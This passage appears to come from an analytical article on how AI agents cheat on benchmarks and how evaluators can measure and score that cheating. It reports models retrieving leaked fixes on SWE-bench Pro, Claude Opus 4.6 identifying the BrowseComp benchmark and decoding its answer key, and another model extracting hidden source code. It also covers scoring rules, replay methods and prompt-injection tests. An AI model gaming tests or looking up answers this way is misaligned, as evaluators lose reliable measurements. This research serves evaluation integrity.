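| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | under 1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.80% | 80.47% | 4.3 |
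| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | GPT-5.4 | 79.00% | 75.20% | 3.8 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | GPT-5.5 | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |

Composer 2.5's score fell the most on Pro, and Jain gives this as one reason why Cursor doesn't treat the model's standard Pro score as reliable. Cursor has an interest in the broader conclusion, because Jain recommends benchmarks built from private code and Cursor has one of its own. But it had little reason to exaggerate the fall in its own model's score.

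How much scores fall depends on the setup. Agents tried to find the existing fix more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping. Cursor also used old containers that still held later versions of the code, which SWE-bench has since removed, so scores on Multilingual might fall less with current containers.

Jain concludes that newer, more sophisticated models cheat far more often than older ones. The score drops for the three versions of Opus are consistent with this, but a drop measures how much an agent needed the fixes it copied, not how often it copied, and an agent can copy many fixes it could have written itself. Cursor publishes audit figures only for Opus 4.8. VentureBeat reports that an audit by the company Datacurve found that Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each passed by reading the answer in more than 12% of the SWE-bench Pro runs it reviewed. Opus 4.6 lost less than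 a point in Cursor's test, so either it needed few of the fixes it copied or it copied less in Cursor's harness.

### How many of the copied fixes the agent needed

Opus 4.8 passed 87.1% of the 731 tasks on SWE-bench Pro, or about 637. If it retrieved the fix in 63% of those successes, it did so on about 401 tasks, which make up 55 points of its score. Closing the routes lowered its score by only 14 points, or about 103 tasks.

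Successes with a retrieved fix: 0.63 × 87.1 = 54.9 points

Loss in the strict harness: 87.1 − 73.0 = 14.1 points

Share replaced, on net: (54.9 − 14.1) / 54.9 = 74%

On net, the agent replaced about three quarters of its copied successes with successes by other routes. An evaluator who had only the audit and marked every copied success as a failure would have cut the score to 32%. With only the ablation, an evaluator might have thought that copying affected about one success in six.

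The figure is net because Cursor publishes total scores, not results for each task. In the strict harness, the agent may have failed some tasks that it had earlier passed without copying, and passed others that it had earlier failed. But it failed only about 197 tasks in the strict harness, so it must have passed at least about 204 of the 401 tasks that it had earlier passed by copying, which is just over half.

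Jain gives no error rate for the auditor, but the auditor's mistakes would not change the estimate much. If the agent had really retrieved the fix in only half of its successes, the share replaced would be 68% instead of 74%.

### What the estimate assumes

Both calculations assume that the auditor read the same runs that produced the score of 87.1%. Jain doesn't say this, but it is likely, since 731 runs is one for each task.

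They also assume that the strict harness closed every route to the fixes. Jain describes the network control as "best-effort", and agents could still reach package sites, where o3 had found a fix in CAISI's tests. If Opus 4.8 still got some fixes this way, it needed leaks for more of its successes than estimated.

Closing the network can also lead agents to cheat in new ways. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that some agents fabricated a software component when they could not download the real one, and did so outside the patch that the benchmark was meant to grade. These runs passed when the grader worked in the agent's own container, and failed when it applied the patch to a fresh one. The paper describes only a few such cases, so this kind of cheating probably had little effect on Cursor's result.

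The loss of legitimate help would bias the estimate in the other direction. If some of the 103 lost tasks depended on online documentation or the project's earlier history, the estimate overstates how much the agent needed the leaks.

Opus 4.8 may also have remembered some of the replacement fixes from training, so the estimate of three quarters doesn't measure how many of the copied fixes it could have worked out for itself.

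Faulty tasks are a further complication. OpenAI's automated review flagged 200 of the 731 tasks as broken, and its human reviewers identified 249. On many of these tasks, a correct fix may fail even though a copied one passes. The automated review left only 531 tasks unflagged, so at least 106 of Opus 4.8's 637 successes must have been on flagged tasks.

Dan and colleagues describe one such task, in which the agent must write code that lists the applications on a Mac. The hidden test expected the name "Sample", but the description led agents to report "Sample.app", and every agent configuration the researchers had run failed. After they added the missing rule to the description, all five systems they ran solved the task. Some of the tasks that Opus 4.8 no longer passed in Cursor's strict harness may have had similar faults, so the fact that it needed the leak to pass them doesn't show that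 it couldn't fix the bugs.

### Other counts from SWE-bench Pro

Dan and colleagues, of Scale AI and Reflection AI, also report a more direct count from their repair of the benchmark. A frontier model, which they don't name, had copied fixes word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of those tasks, or 68%, which is not far from the 74% implied by Cursor's figures. This count covers only the tasks with copied fixes, so changes on other tasks cannot distort it.

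Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, relied even less on the web on the repaired benchmark. The researchers had removed the fixes from the projects' histories, so the open network was the main remaining leak. With the network open, Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs, and in 25 of those it downloaded the project it was supposed to repair. With all network access blocked except the connection to the model itself, it passed 99.4% of the tasks. It failed only four, so it solved at least 21 of the 25 tasks for which it had downloaded the project when the network was open.

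Downloading the project does not prove that the model copied the fix, and the model may have remembered some fixes, because they are older than it is. Still, the result shows why ablations become less useful for detecting cheating as models improve. If a model can pass nearly every task unaided, its score will barely drop when it loses access to the answers, even if it often looked them up before.

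### Anthropic's correction for BrowseComp

Anthropic combined review and removal on a much smaller scale. It tested Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp as a single agent and in a multi-agent setup, where the model could delegate searches to other agents. In March 2026 it corrected both scores after a better detector found more answers that the model had reached in unintended ways.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test* describes the two most striking cases, both from the multi-agent setup. After hundreds of failed searches, the model suspected that the question came from a benchmark. It worked out which one, then found and decoded the published answer key. In one case it confirmed the answer with an ordinary search, and in the other it submitted the answer directly. It tried the same approach on 16 other questions without success.

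Anthropic had not restricted the model's searches, so the model broke no stated rule, but the answer key was still a leak.

The detector flagged 11 of the 1,266 multi-agent answers. Anthropic updated its blocklist and reran those questions with the leaks removed. Eight of the answers were still correct, so the multi-agent score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. The detector also flagged three single-agent answers. Anthropic marked these wrong without rerunning the questions, which lowered the single-agent score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

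Both scores fell by 0.24 points, although the detector had flagged almost four times as many multi-agent answers. If Anthropic had marked all 11 of those wrong too, the multi-agent score would have been about 85.94%, and the advantage of using several agents would have been 2.2 points instead of 2.8. Neither rule is obviously wrong, but using a different one for each score makes the comparison slightly misleading.

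### Selection on success

Opus 4.6 may have lost the three multi-agent answers by chance rather than because it needed the leaks. Anthropic reran only questions that the model had answered correctly, and some of those will fail on a second attempt even if nothing has changed.

Suppose the model has an 80% chance of answering each of the 11 questions correctly on any attempt, with or without the leaks. On average, a rerun would lose 11 × 0.2 = 2.2 of them. The chance of losing at least three is

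1 − [0.8¹¹ + 11 × 0.2 × 0.8¹⁰ + 55 × 0.2² × 0.8⁹] = 0.38

The terms in brackets are the chances of losing none, one and two. A loss of three or more would happen by chance almost two times in five, so it is weak evidence of need. If the model had a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, the same loss would happen about one time in eleven and would be somewhat better evidence.

This bias, called selection on success, arises because a set of past successes includes some lucky ones. If an agent always passes 50 of 100 tasks and passes each of the other 50 half the time, it will pass about 75 in its first run. If the evaluator reruns only those 75, the agent will pass about 62 or 63 of them, which looks like a loss of 12 or 13. If the evaluator also reruns the 25 failures, the agent will pass about 12 or 13 of those, and the total will stay near 75.

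The same pattern appears in real data from Dan and colleagues, who ran the open model GLM-5.3 in two harnesses, Pi and OpenCode, with the same network access. The model solved 12 tasks only in Pi and 11 only in OpenCode. An evaluator who reran only the Pi successes in OpenCode would have seen 12 losses and no gains, and might have blamed OpenCode, even though the overall scores were almost identical.

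Chance is a less plausible explanation for large losses. If each of the 351 copied successes on SWE-bench Pro had an 80% chance of passing again, about 70 would have failed a second run by chance, even with GitHub open. With GitHub blocked, 114 failed, far outside the normal variation. Chance alone could explain that only if the agent's success rate on those tasks was about 68% with GitHub open, which is unlikely for an agent that was copying the official fixes.

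Cursor avoided selection on success by rerunning every task. Dan and colleagues cite another repaired version of the benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro Verified. After its developers blocked leaks, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 of its failures became passes. Because so few failures became passes, chance probably accounts for only a small part of the 186.

When only a few answers are flagged, as in Anthropic's case, the evaluator can rerun each question many times with the leaks in place and many times without them. Eleven questions with 20 attempts in each condition would take 440 runs, about a third as many as attempting every BrowseComp question once.

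### How to score a flagged success

An evaluator who finds that an agent succeeded by using a leak can count the success, mark it as a failure, discard it, or rerun the task with the leak removed. The best choice depends on what the score is for and when the agent turned to the leak.

Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of passing each of 100 tasks honestly, and always passes when it uses a leak. The evaluator wants to know the honest success rate, 80%. If the agent goes straight to the leak on a random half of the tasks, it passes those 50 and 40 of the others. If it instead tries honest work first and uses the leak only when that fails, it passes 80 tasks honestly and the other 20 with the leak.

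| Scoring rule | Agent goes straight to the leak on half the tasks | Agent uses the leak only after failing honestly |
|---|---|---|
| Count flagged successes | 90% | 100% |
| Mark them as failures | 40% | 80% |
| Discard them | 80% | 100% |
| Rerun only the flagged tasks without the leak | 80% | 96% |
| Rerun every task without the leak | 80% | 80% |

Marking flagged successes as failures gives the right score when the agent used the leak only after an honest attempt had failed, but a score that is far too low when the agent went straight to the leak without trying the work. Applied to Cursor's audit, this rule would give Opus 4.8 a score of 32%, although the agent passed 73% of the tasks in the strict harness.

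Rerunning only the flagged tasks works well for an agent that went straight to the leak. But if the agent tried and failed to solve a task before using the leak, a rerun gives it a second chance that it doesn't get on tasks where it failed without using a leak. In the table, such an agent passes 16 of the 20 flagged tasks on the rerun and scores 96%. In the two cases that The Decoder describes, the agent used the leak only after other attempts had failed, so marking those answers wrong would have been fairer than rerunning them. The effect on Anthropic's score is small, because the eight answers that were still correct after the rerun are worth only 0.63 points.

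Discarding flagged runs biases an agent's average score unless those runs are a random selection. If an agent cheats when it is stuck, discarding those runs removes its hardest tasks from the average and makes it look better than it is.

Of these rules, only rerunning every task gives the right answer in both cases, provided the removal closes the leak and changes nothing else. It also takes the most compute. When flagged successes are rare, an evaluator can instead choose a rule for each run by reading the transcript to see whether the agent had tried and failed before it used the leak.

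A public ranking is also meant to discourage cheating. Marking flagged successes as failures makes sense there, even if it understates what some agents can do, because a developer then gains nothing from an agent that copies. Counting them as successes is appropriate only for measuring how often an agent passes with the leaks available.

The choice of rule can matter a lot when cheating is common on the hardest tasks. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

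| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mark as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The interval is so wide because discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about the time horizon. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. Repairing the faults the model exploited and rerunning all the affected tasks, including those it failed, would probably give a more useful estimate than any of these rules.

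## Rerunning an agent from the middle of its own transcript

An evaluator can combine transcript review with ablation in one experiment. The evaluator picks a step from the transcript of a recorded run and restores the environment to its state at that step. The evaluator then changes one thing, such as the agent's action or a tool's output, and runs the agent from that point many times.

Cursor and Anthropic reran whole tasks from the start. This tests whether the agent could have passed if a route had never been available, whereas a replay from the middle tests whether one step mattered, given everything that had already happened.

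The two tests can give different results for the same run. A full rerun of the Django task might show that the model didn't need the leak. But if the evaluator let the model copy the fix and then removed the fix with few steps left, the model might well fail.

If s is the state of the run just before the chosen step, then

Effect of the change = P(pass from s, step changed) − P(pass from s, step unchanged)

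The second term needs its own reruns, because the original result is a poor substitute for it. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, studied agents doing office work for a simulated online shop. They kept only failed runs that rarely recovered when restarted at the first irreversible action, such as a refund. When they restarted these runs at random steps without changing anything, the agents still succeeded 27.7% of the time. Successes were unstable too, as 24 of 65 successful runs passed fewer than four times out of five when restarted at the first irreversible action.

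The unchanged replay also has to start at the same step as the changed one, because the pass rate can vary with the starting step. In one failed run, the agent passed in none of five unchanged replays from step 34, three of five from step 42 and one of five from step 43.

### Causal Agent Replay

Causal Agent Replay, which Shah released in June 2026, is software for finding the step that caused a failure. It can make five changes at a step:

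- draw the agent's action again from the same model
- force a particular action
- replace a tool's output
- edit the history the agent sees
- switch to a different model from then on

The basic method uses only the first of these, the redraw. The software keeps every action before the chosen step, has the model choose again at that step, and runs the agent to the end many times to see how often it still fails.

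Redrawing an early step also redraws every later one, which can make a harmless step look important. Suppose an agent looks up an order at step 2 and wrongly decides to refund it at step 5. Redrawing step 2 gives the agent another chance to decide correctly at step 5, so the failure rate falls. Shah therefore looks for the point of commitment, the latest step where a redraw still has a statistically significant effect. The step identified depends partly on the number of reruns, since more reruns can reveal small effects at later steps.

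This rule selects a single step, so it can't describe a failure that requires two. For such failures, Shah estimates each step's Shapley share. The value of a set of steps is the chance of failure when the agent's original actions at those steps stay fixed and the model resamples the rest.

Shah tested the method on an artificial process that fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. The published figures imply that each step goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. The chance of failure is then 100% if both original actions are kept, 30% if one is kept, and 9% if both are redrawn.

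Share of each step: ½ × [(0.30 − 0.09) + (1 − 0.30)] = 0.455

The software estimated shares of 0.44 and 0.45 for two steps, and about zero for a third, irrelevant step. The total was 0.909, and the correct value was 0.91. With simple redraws, the earlier step would have an effect of 0.91, because redrawing it also redraws the later one. The later step would have an effect of 0.70, so the two effects would add up to 1.61, more than the true total. In another artificial process with one decisive step, the point-of-commitment rule found that step.

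These tests confirm the arithmetic but are weak evidence about real agents. Shah's only example of an agent at work is an illustrative report on a customer-support agent that issued a refund because of an instruction hidden in a customer's message. The software traced the failure to the step where the agent decided on the refund, rather than the later step where it issued the refund. The tools were mock-ups, and Shah gives no accuracy figures for real agents. Shapley shares may also be hard to apply to real agents, because changing an earlier action may leave a later one making no sense, such as editing a file that the agent never created.

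Canale and Soulis provide stronger evidence that replay works on real agents. They had 13 models read 62 failed runs and replace one action in each. The best model's replacements raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over unchanged replay. However, a step where a change rescues the run may not be the step where the run first went wrong. If an agent skipped the refund policy at step 5 and paid the wrong amount at step 40, correcting either step could make the run succeed.

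### The case for running the counterfactual

In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that researchers should run such an experiment before claiming that something in an agent's history made it fail. Researchers often explain failures by reading and labelling finished transcripts, but this can't separate a cause of failure from something that merely occurs alongside it.

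One of their two pieces of evidence comes from ActBench, a set of tests in which attackers hide instructions in material the agent reads. Responses from online services carried the hidden instructions in 84.9% of the successful attacks and 84.6% of the tasks, so they were hardly more common among the successes. After adjustment for the type of task and attack, the odds of success were 1.15 times as high for service responses as for local files, with a 95% interval from 0.63 to 2.02. Because that interval includes 1, the data can't show which carrier is more dangerous.

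A restored environment can also behave differently from the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp took snapshots of a test environment in 24 states and used checksums to confirm that the restored copies were identical. They then ran a fixed script from each copy, with no model involved, and compared it with the original run. Tools in this environment fail at random. The copies behaved differently from the original in 9 of the 24 states when 5% of calls failed, and in 20 states when 20% failed. The snapshots had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which calls would fail. Saving that position removed every difference.

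Only a comparison with the original run revealed the fault. Comparing copies with each other would not have revealed it, because five copies of the same state always matched.

This is good evidence that a common check can miss a faulty restoration, but it isn't good evidence that published explanations of failures are wrong. The script retried failed calls, and its final grade never changed. An evaluator comparing pass rates also doesn't need every random failure to recur, as long as failures are equally common in the restored copies.

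Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose a reporting standard with two requirements:

- **Evidence from an intervention.** Researchers who blame a failure on something in the history should remove it, replace it or attribute it to another source, then continue the agent from a restored state. Alternatively, they can use an estimation method that they have validated against such experiments.
- **A measured check on the restoration.** Researchers should report how closely restored runs match the original when nobody has edited the history. For claims about the exact course of one run, the two should match exactly under the same random numbers. For claims about success rates, the rates should agree within a margin set in advance.

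None of the earlier methods they examined, including Causal Agent Replay, reports such a check. They have not applied the full standard themselves either. Exact replay may also be impossible with models that companies run on their own servers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp re-sent identical requests to one such model with the same random seed, and none of the four replies they could compare matched.

### Restoring real environments

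Canale and Soulis re-execute every recorded action up to the chosen step and confirm that each tool output matches the original byte for byte. This works because their online shop is a simulation with no randomness. In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) restore programming environments to train agents, but they first ran each task three times and kept only the 3,472 tasks that behaved consistently.

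*AgentCheck* (2026) instead stores all tool outputs and feeds them back to the agent with one changed. The evaluator doesn't have to restore the environment, but if the agent makes a call it didn't make the first time, there is no stored output to return.

Live websites are especially difficult to restore. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that had to choose from a list of the actions available on each page. In 32.6% of its 2,071 actions, the model invented one that wasn't on the list. To get pairs of runs that differed only in whether the model invented an action, the researchers took steps where it had made a valid choice, removed that choice from the list and ran the model again.

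The model invented an action in only 38% of these cases and presumably chose something else from the list in the rest. One step later, it chose the same action in the original and altered runs only 28.1% of the time, and the pages it had reached in the two runs shared about half of their combined vocabulary.

This divergence prevented the researchers from comparing the model's internal activity across runs, because the comparison required matching runs. It matters less for comparing pass rates, where each continuation only has to end in a pass or a fail, but the measured effect then includes everything the agent did differently after the change. The 38% figure is also an example of how readily an agent finds a backup route when its first choice is unavailable.

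### Testing a success

Most of this research explains failures. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces one step of a failed run to see whether the agent then succeeds, and *Tracing the Cascade* (2026) removes content that the agent made up and checks for the same result. Li and colleagues also replay successful runs, trying one alternative action at each selected step, but they use the results to train agents, not to look for shortcuts.

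An evaluator could use the same method on the Django run. They would restore the environment to the point where the agent searched the project's history, and replace the output that contained the fix with output that shows no relevant change. They would also have to remove the later versions of the code from the restored copy, or the agent could find the fix by searching again. The table shows invented results for 50 continuations of each kind.

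| Change at the chosen step | Passes out of 50 |
|---|---|
| None | 49 |
| Unrelated output blanked | 47 |
| Fix blanked, later versions still available | 46 |
| Fix blanked, later versions removed | 30 |

Judging by the third row, the output hardly mattered, but the agent may have found the fix again. With the later versions removed, the agent passes 60% of the time. By the earlier bounds for individual successes, there is a 39% to 41% chance that the original success needed the fix at this point. The range is narrow because the agent nearly always passes when nothing changes. Sampling error is a bigger problem, since the 60% has a margin of about 14 points either way.

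The row with an unrelated output shows how much the edit itself disturbs the agent. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-14B on household tasks in a text game. Replacing one observation with a message that it was unavailable lowered the success rate from 81% to 72%. Some of that loss probably came from the missing information, but interruptions have effects of their own. When the agent had received outdated information, the harness rescued ten tasks by looking around again and showing the agent the result. Eight of those ten also succeeded when the harness looked around but hid the result.

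### What could confound the test

The agent may already know or suspect that a leak exists. If it searched the history expecting to find a fix, it may respond to a blank result by looking elsewhere instead of debugging. If it then runs out of steps, the leak will seem more necessary than it would have been for an agent that never looked for one. Roth and colleagues had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row and remember the earlier games. Once a model had opened the planted solution, it almost always did so again, perhaps partly because it now knew where the file was.

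Earlier steps may have given the agent the same information. A list of changes might have shown the title of the fix, or a test file might have revealed the expected behaviour. In half of the valid steps in the web study, the model had already used the same value in an earlier action. When Aghzal and colleagues disrupted the model's processing of the action list, the model could still recover the value from its record of past actions. An evaluator should search the transcript before the chosen step for pieces of the fix and blank those too. This is awkward if the agent mentioned the fix in its own messages, because the evaluator would have to rewrite them.

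Hidden state is harder to deal with. The agent may have saved the fix to a file or started a program that still holds it, and blanking the output changes neither. Liu and Li note that external services can change and that some actions are irreversible, so a transcript is not enough to restore a run. Restoration can also fail without an error, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp found in a second environment. Restoring the database files had no effect because the software kept using a copy in memory.

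Restarting from an earlier step reduces all three problems, because the agent has learned less about the leak and left fewer traces of it. But some continuations will never search the history, so the test is less informative about the original run. A restart from the first step is an ordinary ablation. An evaluator could restart from several points to see when the agent's chance of passing without the leak begins to fall. That would show whether the agent could have succeeded honestly at first but lost the chance by using up its steps on the search.

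This takes a lot of computing. Examining one success from ten starting points, with 50 continuations from each point with the leak and 50 without, would take 1,000 continuations. Li and colleagues replayed at most four steps per run, with one continuation for each, and still used about 70% more computing time than ordinary training on the same number of runs.
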